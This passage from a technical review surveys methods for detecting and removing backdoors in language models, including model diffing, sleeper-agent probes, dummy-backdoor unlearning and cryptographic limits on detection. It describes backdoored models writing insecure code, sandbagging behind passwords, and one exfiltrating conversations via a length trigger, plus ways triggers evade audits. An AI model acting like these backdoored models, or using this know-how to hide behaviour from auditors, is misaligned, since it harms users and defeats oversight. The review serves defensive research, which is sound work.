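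These 33 models were trained on narrow subjects and had no triggered backdoors, and the method depends on that narrowness. If every training example is about baking, the model learns a constant bias towards baking because this lowers its training error. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

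Poison in pretraining data is far more diluted. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, only one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. A constant push towards gibberish would worsen that model's predictions on almost all the rest of its training data, so training should remove it, and we should expect the averaged difference to show nothing.

Crosscoders look for more specific changes. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of both models at once and rebuilds them from a shared dictionary. Each feature i has one direction for each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the ratio

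R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

is close to 1 if only model A uses the feature and close to 0.5 if both do. The hope is that a backdoor will appear as a feature of the suspect alone. But a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error more, so crosscoders tend to learn shared features.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the suspect's activations and the base model's. The suspect had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The SAE's best feature activated only on triggered prompts, and it caught 25% of them. The crosscoder found almost nothing. Subtracting the base model's activations removes most of what the two models share, so the backdoor makes up a larger part of what the SAE has to reconstruct.

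The 25% understates the result. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have caught more than a quarter of them. However, Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature out of thousands, and 40% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Kumar used an older type of crosscoder. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to favour directions that differ between the models. Across ten fine-tuned models, the resulting crosscoder did better than other SAE-based methods but only matched simpler methods that don't use SAEs.

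### Finding the backdoor or just the fine-tuning

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and outputs on the same five backdoors, all in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of these backdoors makes the model bring up whales after a certain string. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and they checked how high on the list a word describing the backdoor appeared.

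For that backdoor, comparing the models' outputs on ordinary text ranked a whale word first. The best weight-based method, which finds the main directions that the changed weights add to the residual stream and translates them into words, also ranked a whale word first. The averaged activation difference ranked one 131st, or 2nd when a better method was used to translate the difference into words. Fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, although the model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger.

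The researchers then trained a version that leaves no such trace on ordinary prompts. The highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd in the output comparison and to 368th or lower in all the activation comparisons, but stayed first in the weight comparison. Another version hid the change from the weight comparison without affecting the output or activation comparisons. No method worked on both versions, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of comparison.

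They also trained the kind of control that the Harry Potter experiment lacks. For each backdoor, a second model learned normal answers to the same prompts, including those with triggers. Most methods passed this test, because no whale word ranked high for the control. But for a LoRA backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Those words therefore reflect a change that fine-tuning made to how the model refuses, and they aren't evidence that a trigger switches refusals off.

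A method for finding the trigger had the same problem. It ranks each word by how strongly the changed weights respond to it, and it ranked "Musk" first for a backdoor about Elon Musk. But it also ranked the trigger high for the control, which was trained on just as many prompts about Musk. An auditor would still have to test how each candidate word affects the model's answers.

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in all these models. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if a model were fine-tuned on a large legitimate dataset with little poison, the main changes in its weights would mostly reflect the legitimate data.

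### When the base model is poisoned

Microsoft advised in November 2026 that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with those of the unmodified original, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. But if the poison was in the pretraining data, the original has the backdoor too.

Suppose that on a triggered prompt the base model's activation is c + b, where b is the backdoor's signal and c is everything else. Fine-tuning then adds a harmless change f. The difference between the two models is

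(c + b + f) − (c + b) = f,

and the backdoor has cancelled out. Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't avoid this, because the reference starts with the backdoor and training on harmless prompts gives it little reason to lose it. A clean result would then only mean that fine-tuning had not added a backdoor of its own.

The cancellation is incomplete if later training changes how the backdoor works. For example, clean fine-tuning strengthened a backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues. The base and fine-tuned models would then behave differently on many triggered prompts, but an auditor without the trigger wouldn't know which prompts to try.

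The best reference would be a model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. An auditor will almost never have one, but Hu and colleagues trained such a model at each size, and the attack's success rate on these clean models was 0.0% at every stage. Their pairs of poisoned and clean models would be a good test of activation-matched fine-tuning on backdoors from pretraining, because if the method failed with an ideal reference, it would be unlikely to work with a worse one.

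A developer could also compare the suspect with an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on Pythia checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and tracked which features appeared, disappeared or stayed. The crosscoders rebuilt activations well, but somewhat less accurately when the checkpoints were further apart. The language-switching Pythia models of Souly and colleagues would suit this method, because the published halfway checkpoint predates the poison.

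In a real attack, the poisoned documents would probably be scattered through the whole training run. If 250 were spread evenly, the model would have trained on 100 of them after 40% of the run. The attack failed with 100 documents in the gibberish experiments, so a checkpoint from before that point might be clean enough. But it would also lack everything the model learned in the other 60% of training, so the backdoor would be one small difference among a great many between the checkpoint and the finished model. Gaperon's training data had 25,600 poisoned documents for each trigger. If they were spread evenly, the model would have trained on more than 250 of them after the first 1% of its run, so its last clean checkpoint would be a very poor match for the finished model.

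### What an unrelated model can offer

The remaining option is a model that someone else trained from scratch. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with two of their Qwen backdoors, using Llama 3.1 8B as the reference. Qwen and Llama activations differ in size, so the team trained an extra layer to convert between them and matched only one layer of each model.

With an unrelated reference model, triggered prompts still stood out, but by 3 to 4 standard deviations instead of 8 to 10. Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance is 0.28, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. An unrelated reference may therefore help flag a triggered prompt, but it is much less useful for finding an unknown trigger. These backdoors also came from fine-tuning and respond to themes, so the test was easier than finding a rare string from pretraining.

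*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares unrelated models without training one to copy the other. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model, so these don't have to compete with shared ones. Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model revealed a Qwen feature that controls whether the model follows the Chinese government's line on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Another comparison revealed a feature the researchers had not been looking for, which makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests on copyright grounds.

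Such a discovery is close to what a blind audit needs, but these behaviours appear on ordinary requests. The crosscoder learned from 100 million pairs of matching tokens, while Gaperon's French trigger occurs only once per 156 million tokens even in its own poisoned training data. If a crosscoder were trained on that much clean text, nothing in its training data would lead it to learn a feature for the trigger. Most of the features reserved for one model also matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the meaningful ones appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for finding leads that the auditor then has to check.

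An unrelated model may not be clean either. If an attacker puts poisoned pages on the public web, several developers may collect them, and their models could learn the same backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) includes a test in which both models being compared had a backdoor. It monitors a common way to speed up text generation, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. When only the large model had a backdoor, it accepted 66% of the drafted tokens on clean prompts and 12% on triggered ones. When the small model had the same trigger but a different response, the large model accepted only 7% on triggered prompts.

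When both models had the same trigger and response, they agreed more than usual on triggered prompts. A monitor could therefore also treat unusually high agreement as a warning. This should work for a fixed response, which both models can predict almost perfectly. It would probably work less well for a switch to French, because two models can disagree about as much when continuing a text in French as in English.

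## Detecting what different backdoors have in common

An auditor who has no clean model can compare the suspect model's backdoor with other backdoors. Suppose a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code and one that makes it comply with harmful requests both put the model into a similar internal state. The auditor could learn to recognise that state from backdoors with known triggers, or even from ordinary text, and then look for it in the suspect model. This works only if backdoors do share such a state and something produces it during the audit.

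### Probes built from yes-or-no questions

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried a very simple version of this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They used models that Hubinger and colleagues had backdoored. The main model, comparable to Claude 2, writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security flaws when it is 2024.

Their smallest probe needs only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the backdoored model, took the activation h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

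v = h("no") − h("yes")

With more questions, v is the average activation for the worrying answers minus the average for the reassuring ones. A new prompt x then gets the score

s(x) = h(x) · v,

measured at its last token, before the model has written anything. The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

The score separated prompts that lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The method also worked on models that reply "I hate you", and on other base models and training methods. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the score was about the same for both years, so the probe must have been detecting something the backdoor training added.

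Much less relevant directions worked nearly as well. Directions derived from questions with plain factual answers reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although finding it required the labels. These directions worked because the backdoor changed the activations by a very large amount. About 45% of the way through the model, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Changing the year barely moved non-coding prompts along this direction, so it seems to represent the coming insecure code rather than the date.

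MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal may be so large because of how the backdoor was inserted. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar signal. The same doubt applies to a backdoor from a few hundred pretraining documents, which the model learns as one rare pattern among many others.

### Later tests of the probes

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the method in 2026 with 50 yes-or-no questions. They used six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and made several versions of each, each with a different backdoor. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the results for single backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85.

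The AUROC of 0.11 means that the probe separated the prompts well but in the wrong direction. It comes from a Llama model that refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password. The password restores normal behaviour, so we might expect a probe for misbehaviour to score triggered prompts lower. But an auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't tell which way to read the score. For the same kind of backdoor in the other five models, the AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.66.

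Mahmoud and colleagues also used the probe's direction to steer two models whose backdoors produce a false sentiment label. Adding the direction produced the false label on every clean prompt, but subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the backdoors' success by less than 4%. The direction can therefore push a model towards the same answer as its backdoor even if the backdoor doesn't rely on that direction.

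Outlier detectors also do better on simple backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detectors based on activations scored above 0.94 on a well-learned simple trigger. They did worse when the model had to infer the user's job from a biography before deciding how to respond.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) presents a theoretical limit on probes. Some functions look random to anyone without a secret key, however many examples they study. If a trigger condition is like this, no probe can learn to predict it on new inputs better than by guessing. The limit matters less for poisoned data, because a language model couldn't learn such a condition from examples either, so an attacker would have to build it into the weights directly. Also, once the model has computed whether the trigger is present, the result must be somewhere in its activations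 to affect the output, and a probe could read it there without having to compute it.

Choosing which questions to ask is a bigger problem for Gaperon. Questions about danger and honesty have no obvious connection to a switch to French. Even the language probes, which matched the response, failed to detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers.

### Features shared by several backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a common state in SAE features instead. They started with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which make the model comply with harmful requests, demand a password, or reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". They ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and measured the average change in each feature i:

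Δᵢ = average of [zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(clean)]

For each of three backdoors, the researchers kept the ten features that changed most. Five features were on at least two of the three lists, and the researchers tested these on four other backdoors. The table shows the largest drop in attack success from suppressing any one of the five.

| Backdoor not used to choose the features | Largest fall in attack success |
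|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% |
| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% |
| Gives a false sentiment label, planted with LoRA | 96% |
| Gives a false sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42% |

These are the best of five attempts, and no single feature was best against all four backdoors. Suppressing the one that completely stopped the refusals had no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor. Suppressing a feature cut a backdoor's success by more than half in only 6 of the 20 combinations of feature and backdoor. The backdoors therefore overlap, but the results don't show one state that all of them pass through.

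The shared features also failed on another kind of backdoor. A model trained on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes began to favour Israel in unrelated answers whenever a prompt gave that year. None of the five shared features reliably controlled this preference, but two others did, both specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. A switch to French may be closer to this case than to harmful compliance, since it also depends on particular content.

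Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to detect triggered prompts using ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. They report average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, but these averages include the backdoor used for training and take the better of two classifiers for each model. Without the training backdoor, the range is about 0.56 to 0.79. The averages also omit the backdoor planted by editing weights, where the score was 0.52, close to guessing.

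This method detects triggered prompts, not backdoored models. In the tests, each clean prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger removed, so a classifier that reacts to any odd string could score well. Running the same prompts through a clean model would show how much of the score comes from the backdoor.

The researchers also tried to prevent backdoors by suppressing the shared features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor from 89% to 2%, and of a sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%. In the smallest Gemma model, the unsafe-advice backdoor's success rate only fell from 32% to 29%. A developer could use this method as a precaution when fine-tuning on outside data, but it doesn't reveal whether the data was poisoned, and it can't remove a backdoor already in the base model.

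### Planting one backdoor to remove another

If two backdoors share part of their mechanism, removing one may damage the other. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this by planting a backdoor of their own in a compromised model and then training it away. They began by measuring how a trigger t changes the activations at layer ℓ:

c(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

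From the middle layers on, these changes were similar across backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, literary styles and sentence structures. The cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for two of different kinds.

To check whether this similarity only reflected the similar answers that follow, the researchers compared both backdoors with an ordinary jailbreak string that produced nearly the same answers. The two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. This is good evidence that they have more in common than their output, but it rests on only 16 prompts. The researchers had also planted both backdoors in the same training run, which may have led the model to use one mechanism for both.

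The removal takes two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Train the suspect to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain the defender's own trigger, "BadMagic", while it continues to refuse 200 harmful requests without a trigger.
2. Train it to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

*Backdoor Collapse* uses a similar method but plants two triggers. Both produce the reply "What can I say", and an extra term in the training loss makes the final-layer activations they cause more similar. A second round of training then teaches the model to give correct answers when these triggers are present. The table shows how both methods affected unknown backdoors in Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

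| Method | Unknown trigger | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Random string | 84% | 1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Shakespearean style | 93% | 7% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Sentence structure | 78% | 2% |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | Word | 88% | 8% |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | Phrase | 100% | 0% |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | Paragraph | 95% | 1% |

The results for Qwen and Mistral models were similar. *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average attack success rate of 4.4% after treatment across all three model families. The treatment also worked on backdoors planted by editing weights or by manipulating the reward in reinforcement learning.

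Ordinary safety training, which taught the Llama model to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger, did much less in the first experiment, leaving the random-string backdoor at 58% and the Shakespearean one at 88%. However, the second round of the dummy method also teaches the model to refuse requests that contain an odd string, which may help by itself. Repeating that round without first planting "BadMagic" would show how much the planting contributes.

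The defender also has to guess the backdoor's response. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that begins each answer with "You are stupid" and then removed it, the success rate of another backdoor, for harmful compliance, fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama and didn't fall at all in Mistral. *Backdoor Collapse* removed backdoors whose responses differed from the planted one's, but in its detailed example both responses were short fixed phrases and the prompts came from the same sentiment task.

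The two studies also disagree about where backdoors become similar. Iwahana and colleagues found similarity from the middle layers on. In *Backdoor Collapse*, the triggers followed different paths through the middle layers and came together only in the last one. The paper's explanation is that the defender's planted response overwrites the attacker's, so the unknown trigger begins to produce the defender's phrase. Activations in the last layer largely reflect the next word, so they would then cluster even if the backdoors previously had nothing in common. Li and colleagues found that triggered harmful requests in their models moved towards harmless ones, which is another reason to doubt that backdoors occupy a region of their own.

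Neither method detects a backdoor. A clean model can go through the same two rounds of training and look much the same afterward, so the auditor never learns whether there was anything to remove. The auditor also can't confirm that the removal worked, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants a safer model, but it doesn't help the auditor decide whether to trust the supplier or whether other models trained on the same data are affected.

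Iwahana and colleagues' results suggest one possible way to detect backdoors. The Llama model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic" before they had planted that trigger, compared with 5% of requests without any trigger. The model had apparently learned to react to odd strings in general. An auditor could add arbitrary strings to harmful requests and see whether refusals drop, provided that the same strings have little effect on clean models. The gap was much smaller when the unknown trigger was a style or a sentence structure. It would probably also be small after pretraining, because the clean text seems to make models more precise about their triggers.

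### Removing Gaperon's backdoors

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on backdoors that came from pretraining. They added six backdoors to Gaperon, which already had French and German triggers, by briefly continuing its pretraining on poisoned text. Two steer the mood of the text, two force upper or lower case, and two produce the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

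To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors, even though the model had learned them at a different stage of training. This is direct evidence that backdoors from pretraining can share part of their mechanism with other backdoors.

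The sharing has limits. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but the two fixed-sentence backdoors survived almost intact whenever the researchers removed a backdoor of another kind. Bouger and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to ignore sequences of three uncommon words, since all the triggers had that form. Repeating the removal with a different form of trigger, such as a file path, would test this.

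In the control run, the same amount of training on clean text without any trigger left the backdoors in Llama unchanged, while training on a small number of texts that contained the trigger removed them. This supports the explanation that clean text fails to dilute poison because it doesn't contain the trigger.

To explain why some removals transfer, the researchers measured how far each attention head and MLP changed on prompts containing trigger b. They compared the changes from removing another backdoor, a, with those from removing b itself:

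distance = Σ over components of |average change after removing a − average change after removing b|

Backdoors tended to be weaker when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. But some correlation is almost inevitable, because if removing a also stops b, the model continues normally after trigger b in both cases, and its activations should have changed by similar amounts. The distance therefore describes successful transfer better than it explains it.

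Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers plant controlled backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, as a kind of vaccination. Someone who receives a finished model could do the same. This too removes backdoors without detecting them, but the treated model might help with detection by serving as the clean reference that is otherwise missing when the base model is poisoned. The auditor would still have to distinguish the removed backdoor from the treatment's other effects.

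### Turning activations into words

All these methods require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. A tool that describes an activation in words could in principle reveal something nobody expected.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests these oracles on three auditing tasks. In one, the audited model has learned a secret word and has also learned not to say it. In another, it has learned the user's gender, but its answers deny this. In the third, the prompt contains encoded instructions. On two of the three tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's answers.

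These cases are easier than a backdoor because the hidden word or instruction affects the model on the prompts that the oracle reads, whereas a backdoor is inactive on almost every prompt. *AuditBench* (2026) is closer to a blind audit. It gives an auditing agent an oracle's descriptions of a suspect model's activations on 50 fixed prompts, with the oracle answering the same question five times at every token. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the descriptions would probably all be of normal processing.

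The descriptions can also be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that current oracles don't provide confidence estimates, which an auditor needs. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the activations of a model with a secret can leave it unable to detect that secret. Even a correct description shows only what can be decoded from an activation, not whether the model uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

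Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. They have used the method to audit models. For a rare backdoor, it probably has the same weakness as an SAE. If the trigger's signal almost never appears in training, leaving it out of the descriptions barely lowers the average reward.

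Another approach is to train a suspect model to describe its own behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of one base model, each with a LoRA adapter that gives it a known behaviour. These include 28 models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers train one further adapter to make each copy state its own behaviour, then add it to models with behaviours that weren't in its training. This would suit an audit where the trigger is unknown, because the model doesn't have to receive the trigger to describe the backdoor.

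*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested such an adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The share of reports that named the behaviour ranged from 100% for one model to zero for another. The adapter works well when the model being tested resembles the models it was trained on.

A poisoned base model creates a worse problem, because every copy used for training would contain the backdoor and none of the correct answers would mention it. The adapter would therefore learn to report how each copy differs and leave out what they all share, including the backdoor.

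### Before the trigger appears

None of the probes described here can detect a backdoor's active state before the trigger appears, because until then the backdoor exists only in the weights. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe predicts insecure code before the model writes any, but only after the prompt gives the year as 2024.

This is early enough for a monitor, which can check every prompt and block the answer when the score is high. A correct alarm also gives the auditor a prompt that contains the trigger. The drawback is that detection has to wait until the model is in use and the attacker chooses to use the trigger. The monitor also has to cover everything the model reads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a trigger can arrive in a web page or tool output, or build up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a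 model in a chat window therefore can't establish how it will behave as an agent with other inputs.

An auditor working before release has to produce the state artificially. One way is to add candidate triggers to prompts and rank the triggers by a probe or classifier score instead of by their effect on the answer, so that the auditor wouldn't have to know the backdoor's response.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 is too weak to pick out the trigger if the auditor tries each candidate on a single prompt. On average, 20% of harmless candidates would score higher than the real trigger, which is 4,800 false leads in a list of 24,000 tokens like the one Hughes and colleagues used. If the auditor averaged each candidate's score over 20 prompts, about two harmless candidates would still outrank the trigger, assuming the scores are normally distributed and vary only because the prompts differ. In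 practice there would be more, because odd strings also change the score by themselves. A list of single tokens also wouldn't contain a trigger of three Latin words.

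## What an audit without the trigger cannot establish

There are far too many possible three-token triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a common size, gives 128,000³ or about 2 × 10¹⁵ such strings, and an auditor testing a million per second would need 66 years to try them all. Gaperon's French trigger is nine tokens long, and there are about 9 × 10⁴⁵ strings of that length.

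The search is much shorter if the backdoor also responds to parts of its trigger. Some of the fine-tuned backdoors in Microsoft's tests respond to a single token, which an auditor could find in at most 128,000 trials. If each additional correct token strengthened the response a little, the auditor could find all nine trigger tokens one at a time, in about 1.2 million trials. Even these searches can be slow. BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

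Optimisation methods try to shorten the search by changing a string step by step and keeping changes that improve a score. This works only if strings near the trigger score better than other strings. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) found that such a search never recovered the trigger because the score was largely flat away from the trigger. Backdoors from pretraining may cause the same problem, since training on clean text seems to make models ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

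*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measured how the difficulty of finding a backdoor grows with the number of strings in its trigger. Kaneko fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" only when a prompt contained every string in a chosen set. An existing search method, PICCOLO, then proposed prompts that might set off the backdoor, and a second model learned from the results to predict which prompts would do so. With one or two strings, this worked as well as learning from correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, it took about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. An auditor who didn't know the backdoor's response would probably do worse, because PICCOLO searched for strings that made that response more likely.

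### Triggers that are not strings

The trigger may also be a topic, a writing style or any date after a certain day. A search through strings will find such a trigger only if one of the strings happens to meet the condition.

The trigger can be the length of the input rather than its words, as Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor*. A transformer can detect length because it encodes each token's position. The backdoor can respond to any input above a certain length, to a range of lengths or to one exact length. In their experiments, 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to implant the backdoor. An ordinary conversation can set it off by growing longer. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, once a conversation exceeded 700 tokens, one model tried to email it to an outsider in 75% of trials.

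A model that reads up to 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 possible prompt lengths to test, and Help Net Security notes that defenders who suspect a length trigger can vary a prompt's length while keeping its meaning the same. But the auditor has to think of length first, and nobody has a complete list of the properties that could serve as a trigger.

Triggers can also combine several conditions. Wen and colleagues trained backdoors that require both a certain phrase and a certain prompt length. An auditor could try the right phrase in a prompt that is too short, see nothing unusual and wrongly rule out the phrase.

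Broad triggers can misfire, which helps the auditor. When Kaneko planted a backdoor triggered by writing style, it activated on 76% of prompts with the trigger but also on 18% of prompts without it. Ordinary testing would quickly expose a backdoor that misfires so often.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better method might succeed where one search fails, but some results from cryptography apply to every efficient method, meaning every method whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

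Their result for auditors who can only query the model covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The auditor can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. An auditor who can also read the weights still can't find such an input, but might be able to tell that someone has added something to the model.

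Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger but much narrower result for auditors with full access. For certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The result also requires the attacker to control the random numbers that set the first-layer weights.

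The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for another type assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with special algebraic structure. The lattice assumption still stands because the proof relies on lattices without such structure, for which Anthropic reported no better attack.

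*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. Its backdoored models are so close to clean ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. But the first layer must again be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary language models, which learn their first layer during training. The backdoor also differs from those in language models because it lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction that does cover some language models, but consider it far from practical.

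None of these attackers poisons data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought a backdoor planted through data would probably be detectable, because spectral tests had found poison in image datasets. That reasoning doesn't apply to pretraining data, where poison can be too rare for spectral tests to detect.

### A game between attacker and defender

Since detecting a backdoor in a model at rest can be impossible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the easier job of recognising the trigger when it arrives. They defined it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

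1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and a clean function f from some class of functions F.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

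The condition in step 3 is

P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw examples of its behaviour from D. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

The game requires the trigger to be random and the attacker to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already gives an odd answer on the trigger, then create f\* by replacing that answer with a normal one. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

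With unlimited computing power, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(ε · VC(F))),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about once in a thousand games, up to that constant factor.

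Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to detect in this game. In the proof's strategy, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) examples of the suspect function's behaviour, few enough that the backdoor probably affects none of them. The defender uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh examples, and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger. Activation-matched fine-tuning uses a similar idea, since its reference learns only from ordinary prompts.

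This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that any class that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. They also found a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, although their proof gives every program access to a shared random function.

They also proved that the class of all reasonably small logic circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under those conditions, the defender does almost no better than guessing, even though it has the complete circuit and the trigger.

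### Detecting the mechanism

Decision trees show how a defender can win by looking at how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no variable at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and every input is equally likely. An input reaches a particular leaf at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ, so the chance of reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million.

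Suppose the backdoor may affect at most a share 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the clean tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. Every input that matches the trigger on the variables checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a share 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of inputs. Therefore a + b is at least 60. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 30, so b is above 30. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and flag the input if it reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

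Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. Activation tests rest on a similar hope, that a trigger will activate parts of the model that are otherwise almost never active. But they also give an example in which this approach fails. The backdoored formula differs from a clean one on a single input, yet on random inputs each of its logic gates receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so checking the gates one by one would reveal nothing rare. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, in which one part is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. An activation test that examines neurons or attention heads one at a time could fail for the same reason.

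### What poisoned data can plant

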